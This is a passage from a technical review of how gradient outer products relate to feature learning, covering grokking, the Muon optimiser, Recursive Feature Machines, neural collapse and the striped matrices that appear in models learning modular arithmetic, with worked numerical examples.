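Later experiments support this result and clarify what the dominant component does. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeats the comparison with several workers that train separately and periodically combine their updates. Keeping only the bulk component closely matched ordinary training and was sometimes slightly faster. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained with Bulk-SGD from the start often matched or exceeded SGD's test accuracy, but training frequently diverged at larger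 learning rates. In *BSFA* (2025), scaling the dominant component mainly affected stability, while scaling the bulk component mainly affected speed. The dominant component thus seems to help keep the weights near the valley floor.

An update's size also affects whether it lowers the loss, since a step across a steep valley can overshoot. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives separate step-size conditions for dominant and bulk updates to lower the expected loss.

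Song and colleagues' experiments show only that the directions of highest curvature are the wrong choice, so training may still work in some other small subspace. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chooses directions by how a network's final weights depend on its initial ones. Training remained effective in one such subspace with only about 300 dimensions.

### Weight changes during grokking

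The weights keep changing during the long plateau before grokking. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) looked for structure in those changes by training small transformers on six operations modulo 97. With a weight decay of 1, the models grokked four of the operations, reaching 90% test accuracy after an average of about 1,900 to 3,400 steps, depending on the operation. Test accuracy on the other two never exceeded 78%.

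Xu saved the attention weights every 100 steps, subtracted their starting values, and applied principal component analysis, which finds the leading eigenvectors of the average outer product of the centred weight changes. This matrix is built from accumulated changes rather than gradients, but it also describes directions in weight space. In the runs that grokked, one direction accounted for 68% to 83% of the variance.

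A high value is partly to be expected, because even a random walk in a very high-dimensional space has about 61% of its variance (6/π²) in its first principal component. Xu compared the runs with random walks and found values 5 to 20 standard deviations higher, so the excess is real. But runs without weight decay, which did not grok, also had moderately high values, so movement along one main direction is not specific to grokking.

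A second measurement gave a clearer signal. Xu took a gradient step on one batch and then on another, repeated the two steps in the opposite order, and measured how far apart the final weights were, relative to the sizes of the steps. This difference is larger where the gradient changes quickly as the weights change. It began to grow 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation, but it also grew 30- to 50-fold for the operations that did not grok, so its growth alone doesn't show that grokking will follow.

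Xu also found that suppressing the part of the gradient outside the main subspace during training prevented grokking, while artificially increasing the order effect did nothing. As in the experiments of Song and colleagues, training needed movement outside the most prominent directions.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, repeated the measurements on two other tasks: SCAN, which requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, and predicting the nesting depth of parentheses. The share of variance in the first component fell before grokking on the parentheses task but after it on SCAN, so it can't serve as a general early warning. The order effect rose before grokking in all 15 parentheses runs that grokked and in all 11 SCAN runs where Xu could detect both events. Artificially increasing the order effect sped up grokking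 on both tasks, unlike in modular arithmetic.

In *Spectral Edge Dynamics*, Xu (2026) follows individual updates instead of the total change since the start. The matrix is the sum of δₜδₜᵀ over a sliding window of about 10 to 30 steps, where δₜ is the change in all the weights at step t. Its non-zero eigenvalues equal those of a much smaller matrix of inner products between the updates, so analysing it takes little compute even for models with 124 million weights. Xu tracks the gap between the few largest eigenvalues and the rest. All 24 runs with weight decay grokked, compared with 1 of 24 without it, and changes in the gap preceded grokking in every case.

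That control doesn't isolate grokking, because weight decay adds its own term to every update and can change the eigenvalues whether or not the network groks. It would be more informative to compare runs with the same weight decay but different outcomes, such as those in Xu's arithmetic experiments, where networks failed to grok two of the operations.

### Optimisers that rescale the gradient

If progress depends on directions where the gradient is small, enlarging the gradient in those directions should speed up learning. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob, 2025) applied this idea to grokking. In a two-layer network learning addition modulo 97, the largest singular value of the hidden layer's gradient was much larger than the smallest throughout training. Like polar updates, the paper's method makes all the gradient's singular values equal. On modular addition and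 multiplication, networks trained with this method generalised after only a few epochs, while ordinary gradient descent had a long plateau.

They explain the delay with a linear classifier that has two inputs. The correct answer depends only on the first input, and the second has a small variance ε. Gradient descent quickly learns a weight for the first input that separates the training examples. The weight on the second input should shrink to zero, but each step only multiplies it by 1 − ηε, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the weight takes 10,000 steps to fall to about a third of its starting value. If it starts large, test accuracy stays poor until it has shrunk enough. The AGOP, wwᵀ, shows this progress because its leading direction gradually turns towards the first input. The example shows that unequal gradients can cause a grokking-like delay, but the classifier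 has no hidden layer in which to learn features.

Several widely used optimisers also rescale gradients with second-moment matrices. Adam divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of that weight's squared gradients, which uses only the diagonal of such a matrix. Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, works with whole weight matrices. If V is a running average of a layer's gradients, Muon approximately replaces it with

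(VVᵀ)^(−1/2) V

which makes all the non-zero singular values equal to one. At the first step, V is simply the gradient G, so the matrix involved is GGᵀ.

In *How Does Orthogonalization Adapt to the Neural Network Hessian Structure?*, Deng, Goyal and colleagues (2026) calculate GGᵀ at the start of training, averaged over random starting weights rather than over examples, and find that its diagonal entries grow faster than the others as networks get wider. The entry in row a and column b is the inner product of rows a and b of the gradient. Each diagonal entry is a sum of squares, so its terms can't cancel, while most terms of an off-diagonal entry cancel on average because the two rows depend on independent random weights. The table shows how the entries grow with the hidden width m in the cases where the off-diagonal entries don't vanish.

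| Weight matrix | Diagonal | Off-diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | m³ | m² |
| ReLU network with one hidden layer, first layer | m | constant |
| ReLU network with one hidden layer, second layer | m² | m |

The off-diagonal averages are exactly zero in the hidden layers of deep linear networks and in the query, key and value matrices of a simplified attention layer. Deng and colleagues also tested three language models, Qwen3.5, Granite-4.0 and Llama-3.2, each with about a billion weights set to random starting values. The diagonal became more dominant as width increased in all the attention matrices they measured.

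When GGᵀ is diagonal, Muon's formula divides each row of the gradient by its length. Each row corresponds to the weights that feed one unit. Earlier studies found that a layer's Hessian is also dominated by blocks that each correspond to one unit, and Deng and colleagues argue that this shared structure helps explain why Muon suits neural networks. Their theory covers only the start of training, but they cite measurements suggesting that the diagonal stays dominant later.

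At that stage, the averaged matrix contains little information about the task. In the matrix factorisation model, it approaches a multiple of the identity as the width grows, and the target affects only the smaller terms.

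## Can gradient outer products give a model features without gradient descent?

A gradient outer product can supply features to a model that cannot learn them itself. The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), which Radhakrishnan and colleagues introduced together with the Neural Feature Ansatz, fits a classical model, computes its AGOP, uses that matrix to reweight the inputs, and fits the model again. RFM does not train weights by gradient descent, yet on several image tasks it finds nearly the same input features as the first layer of a neural network.

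### Kernel regression

Kernel regression predicts the value at a new point x from its similarity to each of the n training inputs:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

The kernel K measures how similar two points are. A common choice is the Laplace kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−γ|x − z|), which equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by γ. Training only has to find the weights αᵢ. Requiring f(xᵢ) = yᵢ at every training point gives n linear equations in n unknowns, which a computer can solve directly. Ridge regularisation adds a small constant to the diagonal of the system's matrix, so that the model no longer has to fit noise in the data exactly.

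For example, take two training points on a line, x = 0 with y = 1 and x = 1 with y = 0, and let γ = 1. Their similarity is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The equations α₁ + 0.37α₂ = 1 and 0.37α₁ + α₂ = 0 give α₁ ≈ 1.16 and α₂ ≈ −0.43. The model then predicts 0.44 halfway between the two points.

The kernel stays the same regardless of the data, which is why *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes feature learning as "natively absent" from these models. This is a serious handicap when most inputs are irrelevant. Suppose the target is x₁x₂ and there are 50 inputs, all independent standard Gaussians. The squared distance between two random points averages 100, with 2 from each coordinate, so x₁ and x₂ contribute only 4. Two points with the same x₁ and x₂ are still at a squared distance of about 96, so their similarity under the kernel is hardly higher than that of a random pair.

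### The algorithm

RFM replaces the ordinary distance with a weighted one,

|x − z|²_M = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z)

where M is a d × d matrix with no negative eigenvalues. Using this distance is the same as multiplying every input by M^(1/2) and then applying the ordinary kernel. The algorithm goes as follows.

1. Set M to the identity, so that all directions count equally.
2. Solve for the weights αᵢ that fit the training data under the current M.
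3. Compute the fitted function's AGOP, G, over the training inputs.
4. Replace M with Gˢ.
5. Go back to step 2.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used G itself in step 4, so s = 1. Later work commonly takes s = 1/2, according to *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (2026). The loop runs for a set number of rounds, and *xRFM* (2025) notes that in practice one keeps the round with the best score on validation data. *K-Inverse-RFM* points out that any differentiable predictor could replace kernel regression, but kernel regression is appealing because it can fit complicated functions and has no feature learning of its own.

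M plays the same role here as WᵀW in the first layer of a network. If the iterations converge, M equals Gˢ, as in the ansatz. RFM builds in this relation, which is only a conjecture for trained networks.

### One round on x₁x₂

In the earlier example, where the target is x₁x₂ and 48 inputs are irrelevant, the first fit will be poor if data is limited. As an illustration, its AGOP might be diag(1, 1, 0.04, …, 0.04). The fitted function then responds most to x₁ and x₂, but noise gives every other input some influence. With s = 1/2, the new M is diag(1, 1, 0.2, …, 0.2). The relevant inputs now contribute 4 of an average squared distance of 23.2, or 17%, up from 4%. Points that agree on x₁ and x₂ now count as more similar than before, so the second fit can draw on more useful neighbours.

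The loop also reinforces itself through the chain rule. The second fitted function has the form h(M^(1/2)x), where h is an ordinary kernel fit to the transformed inputs. Its AGOP is

G = M^(1/2) H M^(1/2)

where H is the AGOP of h. Suppose H is no better than the first AGOP, with relevant entries 25 times as large as irrelevant ones. The ratio in M was 5, so the ratio in G is 125, and taking the square root gives a ratio of about 11 in the next M. Further rounds bring it to 25, at which point x₁ and x₂ contribute about half of the squared distance. In reality H should improve as well, because the distances improve. With s = 1 nothing damps the process, and the ratio grows by a factor of 25 in every round.

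Mistakes can grow in the same way. If the first AGOP is zero along a direction that matters, the new distance doesn't depend on that direction, so the next fit can't vary along it and no later round can recover it.

The method therefore depends on the first AGOP being roughly right even though the first fit is not. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* shows why this is possible when the target is a polynomial and every input coordinate is 1 or −1. With d input coordinates, a kernel needs about d⁴ examples to predict a polynomial of degree four accurately. But if the part of the polynomial of degree two or less involves every relevant direction, slightly more than d² examples are enough for the leading eigenvectors of the AGOP to match those directions. For d = 100, ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 examples instead of 100 million.

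The theorem covers only one round and requires the relevant directions to be spread over many inputs, which excludes targets like x₁x₂ that depend on individual coordinates. But the paper's experiments with the full loop are consistent with the theorem. RFM found the relevant directions well before its predictions were accurate, and later rounds reduced the error.

### Better features at zero training loss

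When a network improves during training, its features, later layers and training loss have usually all changed together. RFM isolates the effect of the features. Step 2 solves the prediction problem from scratch in every round, and only M carries over. Without ridge regularisation, the training loss is zero every time. So if accuracy on new data rises from one round to the next, the change in M must be the cause.

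Radhakrishnan and colleagues showed this with a planted shortcut. They took photographs of 500 aeroplanes and 53 trucks and added a small star to the upper left corner of each, black or white depending on the class. The test set had 800 images of each class, so always answering "aeroplane" would score 50%. A network with two hidden layers soon reached almost 100% accuracy on the training images and about 80% on the test images. As training continued, the star's pixels became prominent in its first-layer NFM, and test accuracy rose to 99.38%.

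RFM went through a similar change on the same images. Its training accuracy was 100% in every round, while its test accuracy rose from 55.8%, barely above chance, to 100%, and M also came to highlight the star. A late rise in test accuracy therefore requires neither gradient descent nor a falling training loss. But the star is a very simple feature, and we can't tell from this experiment whether RFM would find features that a network needs several layers to build.

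Even when the training loss is zero, the loop could still be lowering some other quantity. Boix-Adsera and colleagues argue that RFM can be viewed as an attempt to minimise the kernel model's loss plus a penalty on the squared entries of the matrix that transforms the inputs. Earlier work made a similar claim, but its theory covered only a single training example. If Boix-Adsera and colleagues are right, RFM rules out falling training error as the explanation for better features, but a steadily falling regularised objective could still explain them.

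### Comparison with the features of networks

RFM has no hidden layers, so its M can only be compared with a network's first layer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found a correlation above 0.99 between the top eigenvector of M and the top eigenvector of the trained network's first-layer NFM on 12 classification tasks with CelebA photographs. They also report high correlations on images of house numbers and on low-rank polynomials.

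The correlation for faces is impressive, but some of it could come from the way faces vary within a set of similar photographs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues remark that the top eigenvectors strongly resemble those of two much older face recognition methods, Eigenfaces and Fisherfaces, and Eigenfaces doesn't use labels at all. The star experiment is cleaner evidence on this point, because a pattern in the corner of the image matters only through its relation to the label. A correlation between top eigenvectors also ignores all the other directions.

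### Results on tabular data

Tabular data, where each example is a row of measurements, is a natural test for RFM because neural networks have no particular advantage on it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues ran RFM on the same benchmark of 121 classification tasks they had used to test the ansatz. The last column gives the share of datasets on which a method reached at least 95% of the best method's accuracy.

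| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Datasets within 95% of the best (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RFM | 85.37 | 85.96 |
| Laplace kernel | 83.76 | 74.38 |
| Neural tangent kernel | 82.70 | 68.60 |
| Random forest | 81.96 | 68.60 |
| Gaussian support vector machine | 81.81 | 69.75 |
| Neural network | 79.37 | 53.72 |

The neural tangent kernel is the kernel that a very wide network approximates. A random forest averages many decision trees, and it had been the best of 179 methods in an earlier comparison on this benchmark. RFM took 40 minutes to run on the whole benchmark, compared with 5 hours for the neural networks.

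RFM beats the neural networks by 6.0 percentage points, but the plain Laplace kernel already beats them by 4.4. Learning M adds the other 1.6 points, which removes about a tenth of the kernel's errors. Most of RFM's lead over networks on this benchmark therefore comes from using a kernel, and only the comparison with the Laplace kernel measures what the AGOP contributes. The gain from learning M was generally larger on the larger datasets. On a second benchmark, RFM also generally outperformed tree-based models and neural networks, using 3,600 hours of computation against 20,000 for the other methods.

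Later versions adapt RFM to particular settings. *xRFM* combines it with a tree that divides the data into regions. It ranked first among 32 methods on 100 regression datasets and was competitive with the best methods on 200 classification datasets. *K-Inverse-RFM* modifies the algorithm for mathematical tasks with corrupted data, where the original performs worse than neural networks. Researchers also use RFM to detect and steer concepts inside language models, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues describe its monitoring performance as state of the art.

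### Driving the loop with FACT

If RFM works because it enforces the ansatz, a loop that enforces a different relation might do worse. Boix-Adsera and colleagues tried this with FACT, their exact formula for WᵀW at the end of training. FACT is easier to compute for a kernel than for a network. The solution of ridge regression satisfies

αᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ)) / (nλ)

where λ is the strength of the regularisation. The small errors and the small λ combine into the ordinary weights αᵢ, so the formula no longer involves dividing one tiny number by another.

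Their update sets M to the square root of FACT·FACTᵀ, the symmetric version of the formula. This update was unstable on modular arithmetic, so they also tried taking a kind of geometric average with the previous M. On 120 datasets from the UCI collection, the source of the tabular benchmark, average test accuracy was 85.22% for the first version, 84.99% for the averaged one, 85.10% for ordinary RFM and 83.71% for the plain Laplace kernel. The three feature-learning methods scored within a quarter of a point of one another, and all beat the fixed kernel by more than a point.

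The near tie is less surprising given that, for kernels that depend on xᵀMz, the AGOP and FACT·M differ only in the similarity weight they give each pair of training points, and these weights were nearly proportional on modular addition. For the quadratic kernel (xᵀMz)², the FACT weight for a pair is 2xᵢᵀMxⱼ and the AGOP weight is 4xᵢᵀMΣMxⱼ, where Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the training data. These weights are proportional for every pair if MΣM is a multiple of M, which happens when the transformed inputs M^(1/2)x are spread equally over all the directions that M keeps. If the spread is uneven, the AGOP gives extra weight to the directions in which the inputs are more spread out.

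RFM's accuracy shows that reweighting inputs by sensitivity is useful, but it is weak evidence for the ansatz in particular, because an update derived from the condition for training to stop does equally well on these tables.

### A provable case: linear models

Mathematicians had already studied something very close to RFM for linear models. *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy, 2024) shows the connection through the problem of reconstructing a matrix known to have low rank from a few measurements, such as some of its entries. A 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 has 10,000 entries but only 975 degrees of freedom, so it should be possible to fill in most of the entries from the rest.

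Linear RFM looks for a matrix Z = WM that agrees with the observed entries. It first finds the W with the smallest sum of squares for which this holds. It then updates M to (ZᵀZ)^α, where ZᵀZ is the AGOP of the linear model. M multiplies the inputs directly, so α corresponds to s/2 in the kernel version.

A 2 × 2 matrix is enough to see it work. Let three entries be 1 and the fourth, t, be unknown:

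Z = [1 1; 1 t]

Only t = 1 gives a matrix of rank one. In the first round M is the identity, and the smallest solution sets t = 0. With α = 1/2, the next round minimises the trace of Z(Z₀ᵀZ₀)⁻¹Zᵀ, where Z₀ is the previous solution. This makes it expensive to use directions in which Z₀ was weak. Working out the minimum gives

t_new = (1 + t_old)/2

so t goes from 0 to 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and on towards 1. Each round halves the distance to the low-rank answer, although the algorithm contains no explicit instruction to reduce the rank.

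Statisticians call this procedure iteratively reweighted least squares, and its convergence guarantees carry over to linear RFM for suitable exponents. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy also prove that, with a small constant ε added to the eigenvalues of ZᵀZ, the loop's fixed points are critical points of a penalty on the singular values of Z. For α = 1/4 the penalty is approximately their sum, a standard substitute for rank. For α = 1/2 it is approximately the sum of their logarithms, which favours low rank more strongly. It remains a conjecture that the loop recovers the true matrix with high probability when ε = 0.

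In their experiments on filling in missing entries, α = 1/2 did best, and in some cases needed thousands fewer observed entries than either three-layer linear networks or direct minimisation of the sum of singular values. But the best exponent depends on the problem: in sparse linear regression, where most coefficients are zero, α = 1/4 did better, performing about as well as the standard method of minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

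Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, follow the loop round by round on noisy data with several outputs. They assume inputs that are uncorrelated and have equal variance. With unlimited data, the first ridge fit is then the true linear map divided by 1 + λ, so its AGOP has exactly the right eigenvectors. All later rounds keep these directions and change only their weights. If a direction has true strength m and the current fit gives it strength f, the next fit gives it approximately

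mf/(f + λ)

when their smoothing constant is negligible. Take λ = 1 and two directions of strengths 5 and 0.5. The first fit gives 2.5 and 0.25. The strong direction then rises through 3.57 and 3.91 towards 4, and the weak one falls through 0.10 and 0.05 towards 0.

Cheng and colleagues prove that, with n examples in d dimensions, the error in the learned matrix stays of order √(d/n) at every round, even though each round reuses the same data and starts from the last round's errors. The result relies on the simple distribution of the inputs and on a linear target, so it doesn't apply to the x₁x₂ example, which no linear model can fit.

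### A layered version and deep neural collapse

RFM learns features of the input only. Deep RFM, a layered version, repeats the process on hidden representations. Beaglehole, Súkeník and colleagues (2024) use it to explain a regularity in trained classifiers in *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse*.

Neural collapse appears when training continues long after a classifier has fitted its data. In the last hidden layer, the vectors for training examples of the same class converge towards a single point. The class means move towards equal distances from the overall mean, with equal angles between them measured from that mean. With ten classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/9. *Deep* neural collapse is the same pattern in earlier layers. The usual theory treats the hidden vectors as free variables and leaves out the training inputs.

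Each layer of Deep RFM fits a kernel model to the current vectors, computes its AGOP M, and multiplies the vectors by M^(1/2). It then passes them through fixed random weights and a nonlinear function. After 18 layers, the vectors for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training images had almost completely collapsed. Multiplying by M^(1/2) caused all of the shrinkage within classes, and the random step slightly reversed it.

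A linear model shows why the AGOP has this effect. Suppose f(x) = βᵀx fits the labels exactly, where the label yᵢ is a list with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Its AGOP is M = ββᵀ, so the inner product of two transformed examples is

xᵢᵀMxⱼ = (βᵀxᵢ)ᵀ(βᵀxⱼ) = yᵢᵀyⱼ

This is 1 if the examples belong to the same class and 0 if they don't, so after one step all examples of a class land on the same point, and different classes are at right angles. For kernels that are nearly linear, Beaglehole and colleagues prove that each layer removes a constant fraction of the remaining distance to collapse, down to a small error. Collapse from the first layer requires at least as many dimensions as training examples.

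With that many dimensions, a linear function can usually fit arbitrary labels, and the derivation also holds for such labels. So the AGOP can produce collapse on labels unrelated to the images, and collapse alone is not evidence that a model has found features that will help on new data.

To look for the same mechanism in ordinary networks, Beaglehole and colleagues split each fully connected layer into the part of W determined by WᵀW and the rotation and nonlinear function that follow. In fully connected and convolutional networks trained from small starting weights, most of the reduction in within-class variation relative to between-class variation happened in the first part. Linking this reduction to the AGOP relies on the ansatz, which was only moderately accurate here, with an average correlation of 0.74 between the NFM and the AGOP for both a fully connected network on MNIST and a convolutional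 one on CIFAR-10. The symmetrical arrangement of the class means was strong only in the last layer, so in these networks the AGOP could account for the shrinking of the classes but not for the full pattern in every layer.

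## How do gradient outer products change when a model groks modular arithmetic?

When a model groks modular arithmetic, its AGOP gradually develops diagonal stripes. The stripes start to form while the model still gets almost every new example wrong. This happens in both neural networks and Recursive Feature Machines (RFMs). Building the stripes into the inputs in advance speeds up learning or makes it possible with less data.

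### The task

Arithmetic modulo p wraps round to 0 at p, so 40 + 30 = 9 modulo 61. In most of the experiments in *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained models to add, subtract, multiply or divide modulo 61.

The models receive no information about the size or order of the numbers. Each number becomes a list of p entries with a single 1 marking its position, which is called a one-hot encoding. The input joins the lists for the two numbers, and the label is the list for the answer. Modulo 3, the fact 1 + 2 = 0 becomes

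- input: 0 1 0 0 0 1
- label: 1 0 0

For arithmetic modulo 61, each input has 122 entries and each label has 61. There are 3,721 possible pairs of numbers, or 3,660 for division, which excludes zero as a divisor. A random subset of the pairs forms the training set, and the rest form the test set.

The most similar inputs have different answers here, contrary to the usual assumption. Two different pairs are at a squared distance of 2 if they have the same first or second number, and 4 otherwise. Changing only one of the two numbers always changes the sum, so the nearest training examples to a new pair all have the wrong answer, and every example with the right answer is as far away as possible. In the slides for a 2025 conference talk, Mallinar and colleagues note that standard kernels do not generalise on this task.

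### A sudden jump at zero training loss

RFM alternates between fitting a kernel model and using the model's AGOP, G, to reweight the inputs. Mallinar and colleagues ran it with a Gaussian kernel and with the quadratic kernel (xᵀMz)², setting M to G^(1/2) after each round. They used no ridge regularisation, so the model fitted the training data exactly in every round.

For all four operations, test accuracy with the quadratic kernel stayed near zero for about eight rounds, and the test loss hardly changed. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. In a separate run on addition modulo 59, the test loss began to fall around round 10, and accuracy jumped a few rounds later.

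Accuracy can jump even when a model has been improving steadily, because an answer counts as wrong until the correct output exceeds all the others. The test loss has no such threshold, but it averages over 61 outputs, 60 of which should be zero, so it could still hide progress on the correct output. Mallinar and colleagues therefore plotted the loss on the correct output alone. It stayed flat and then fell at the same time as the total loss.

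As in the star experiment, only the change in M can explain the jump. In the abstract of the published version (2025), Mallinar and colleagues describe the transition as "completely determined by feature learning".

Mallinar and colleagues also trained a single RFM on both x + y and x² + y² modulo 61, with an extra input to indicate which one to compute. The model learned the two tasks at different times, in two separate jumps.

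### The striped matrix

At the end of training on addition or subtraction, M is a 122 × 122 matrix with the approximate form

M = [A Cᵀ; C A]

where each block is 61 × 61. Block A equals c₁I + c₂J, where I is the identity, J is a matrix of ones, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. It therefore treats all numbers alike. The stripes are in C, which is a circulant matrix, so each diagonal has a single value and continues on the opposite side when it reaches the edge.

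A short calculation shows why this pattern suits addition. Write c(k) for the value on the diagonal k places to the right of the main one, with k wrapping round modulo 61. Take two pairs, (a, b) and (a′, b′), with a ≠ a′ and b ≠ b′. Before squaring, the quadratic kernel gives their similarity as

xᵀMx′ = c(a − b′) + c(a′ − b) + 2c₂

If the pairs have the same sum, then a − b′ = a′ − b, so both values come from the same stripe. For example, (10, 20) and (25, 5) both sum to 30, and both differences are 5. For (10, 20) and (25, 6), which have different sums, the differences are 4 and 5.

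Suppose the stripes have random values of 1 and −1, and ignore the constant. Two pairs with the same sum then give 2 or −2, which squares to 4. Two pairs with different sums give 4 about half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 2. Before reweighting, when M was the identity, two different pairs with the same sum always had a similarity of 0. The stripes therefore give examples with the right answer a higher similarity on average, and kernel regression can combine this weak signal over many training examples.

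For subtraction, two pairs have the same answer when a + b′ = a′ + b, so by the same reasoning the entries of C should depend on the sum of the row and column numbers. C is then a Hankel matrix, and its stripes run in the other direction. Mallinar and colleagues call both kinds of matrix "circulant".

Some circulant matrices would not help. If C were all ones, it would not distinguish between sums. C also has to be asymmetric. If stripes 5 and −5 had the same value, (10, 20) would be as similar to (25, 15), which sums to 40, as to (25, 5), which sums to 30. And if C had only one stripe, k, each pair (a, b) would be strongly similar to only one of the 60 other pairs with the same sum, (b + k, a − k).

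*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* describes training sets that lead RFM to this single-stripe matrix. In one experiment, RFM is trained on every pair modulo 61 except the doubles, (a, a). Swapping the two numbers in every pair leaves this training set unchanged. With such training sets, the off-diagonal blocks have one prominent stripe, which matches each pair (a, b) with (b, a). A double is its own match, so the stripe doesn't help RFM predict the held-out doubles, and test accuracy was 0%.

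Removing one more pair at random broke the symmetry, and test accuracy with the Gaussian kernel rose to 98%. The quadratic kernel needed about 200 removals to reach 91%. In another experiment, RFM started with a single-stripe matrix and trained on a random half of the pairs modulo 29. It got a test pair right exactly when that pair's match was in the training set. A useful matrix therefore needs many stripes, which RFM finds from random training sets.

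The AGOPs of the trained RFMs and networks had full rank, so grokking here does not mean discarding all but a few input directions, although four would be enough. Mallinar and colleagues construct a solution that places each number k at the point (cos 2πk/p, sin 2πk/p) on a circle. The answer then depends on two coordinates for each of the two numbers, so this model's AGOP has rank 4. In the trained models' AGOPs, the pattern of the entries is what matters, and a list of the largest eigenvalues would not show it.

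### Finding the stripes for multiplication

For multiplication and division, the blocks of M show no obvious pattern until we reorder their rows and columns by discrete logarithm. Discrete logarithms turn multiplication into addition in modular arithmetic, just as ordinary logarithms do in ordinary arithmetic.

Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1, which include every non-zero number. The discrete logarithm of a number is its position in this list, so log 2 = 1, log 4 = 2, log 3 = 3 and log 1 = 4. To multiply 2 by 4, we add their logarithms, 1 + 2 = 3, and look up the number whose logarithm is 3. That number is 3, which is correct because 8 = 3 modulo 5. The logarithms are added modulo 4, one less than the original modulus.

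Mallinar and colleagues moved the entry in row r and column c of each off-diagonal block to row log r and column log c, where log is the discrete logarithm with base 2. They left row and column zero in place because these contained only zeros. The remaining 60 × 60 blocks then had clear stripes.

Reordering could not have created this pattern by chance. A 60 × 60 matrix has 3,600 entries, but a circulant one has at most 60 different values, and the order comes from number theory and was not chosen to produce stripes. Mallinar and colleagues also prove that the choice of base for the logarithms doesn't matter. Switching to another valid base multiplies every logarithm by a fixed number, so entries on the same diagonal stay together.

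### Two measures of hidden progress

Circulant deviation measures how much the values vary along each diagonal of C. If mₖ is the mean of the entries on the wrapped diagonal k, then

D(C) = (1/‖C‖²) Σₖ Σᵢ (C_{i,i+k} − mₖ)²

where ‖C‖² is the sum of all the squared entries. For a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 3), the main diagonal has the values 1 and 3, which are each 1 away from their mean. The other diagonal has two 2s. The deviation is therefore 2/18, or about 0.11. Changing the 3 to a 1 makes the matrix circulant and reduces the deviation to 0. For a 61 × 61 matrix of independent random entries with mean zero, it would be about 0.98.

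AGOP alignment, ρ(Gₜ, G*), is the cosine similarity between the AGOP in round t, Gₜ, and the AGOP of the finished model, G*. It doesn't require knowledge of the final pattern, so it also works for multiplication and division without reordering. Mallinar and colleagues compare with the finished model rather than the target because a modular operation is defined only on whole numbers, so it has no unique gradient and therefore no unique EGOP.

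In the RFM experiments, both measures improved gradually from the start, while the test loss was flat. Circulant deviation fell almost linearly for the first ten rounds and was close to zero by the end.

The timing of changes in these two measures is more informative than their final values. AGOP alignment has to end at 1 because the last comparison is between the final matrix and itself. A low circulant deviation doesn't guarantee a useful matrix, since a matrix of ones and a matrix with a single stripe both have a deviation of zero. But both measures change gradually, starting several rounds before the test loss moves, and their definitions don't require this.

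Neither measure could have predicted the jump, because AGOP alignment requires the finished model and circulant deviation requires knowing what pattern to look for. For multiplication, that includes knowing the right order for the rows and columns. Mallinar and colleagues therefore call both measures *a posteriori*.

They also varied the amount of training data, running RFM for 30 rounds each time on addition modulo 97. Final test accuracy rose sharply when the training set reached about 25% of all pairs, but final test loss and AGOP alignment improved gradually as the amount of data grew. During training, however, accuracy and test loss both changed suddenly.

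### The same pattern in neural networks

Mallinar and colleagues then trained networks of the form f(x) = W₂(W₁x)², which have no biases and square the value of each of their 1,024 hidden units. They trained on a random half of the pairs modulo 61 for 50 epochs, using squared error and a weight decay of 1. The optimizer was AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step.

The networks reached 100% accuracy on the training data while test accuracy was still zero, and then generalised quickly. As in RFM, the loss on the correct output followed the total test loss.

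After training, the first-layer NFM, W₁ᵀW₁, and the square root of the AGOP both had striped blocks like those of RFM, although for multiplication and division the matrices had to be reordered to show them. The Pearson correlations between the two matrices were 0.955 for addition, 0.942 for subtraction, 0.924 for multiplication and 0.929 for division.

As in other networks, some of this correlation may come from the shared weights and a shared diagonal. The stripes are better evidence of a common structure, since random starting weights wouldn't produce them.

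For 5 to 10 epochs, circulant deviation and AGOP alignment improved while the test loss was still high and not falling. These gradual improvements were less consistent than in RFM. AGOP alignment rose almost linearly at first for all four operations, but circulant deviation began improving later for addition and subtraction than for multiplication and division. The training loss was also falling throughout, so these runs don't isolate the effect of the features as the RFM runs do.

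### Supplying the stripes in advance

To test whether the stripes help, Mallinar and colleagues built them into the inputs. They drew 61 random numbers between 0 and 1, assigned them to the stripes of C, and set A to I − J/61. They multiplied every input by the fourth root of the resulting matrix, then trained an ordinary Gaussian kernel with no further reweighting. For multiplication, they arranged the stripes by discrete logarithm.

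The kernel generalised on both addition and multiplication, and did better than RFM. Generic values on the stripes are therefore enough for generalisation, as in the calculation with random 1s and −1s. But the comparison is uneven, because the random matrix already contains the structure of the task, while RFM has to find it from the training examples.

In another experiment, they took the matrices from an ordinary RFM run on addition modulo 97 and made each one exactly circulant. They rescaled each matrix so that its diagonal entries were equal, replaced the diagonal blocks with I − J/97, and rebuilt C by repeating its first column with the appropriate shifts. They then fitted a new kernel model with each corrected matrix. These models had lower test loss than the originals and reached high accuracy in earlier rounds.

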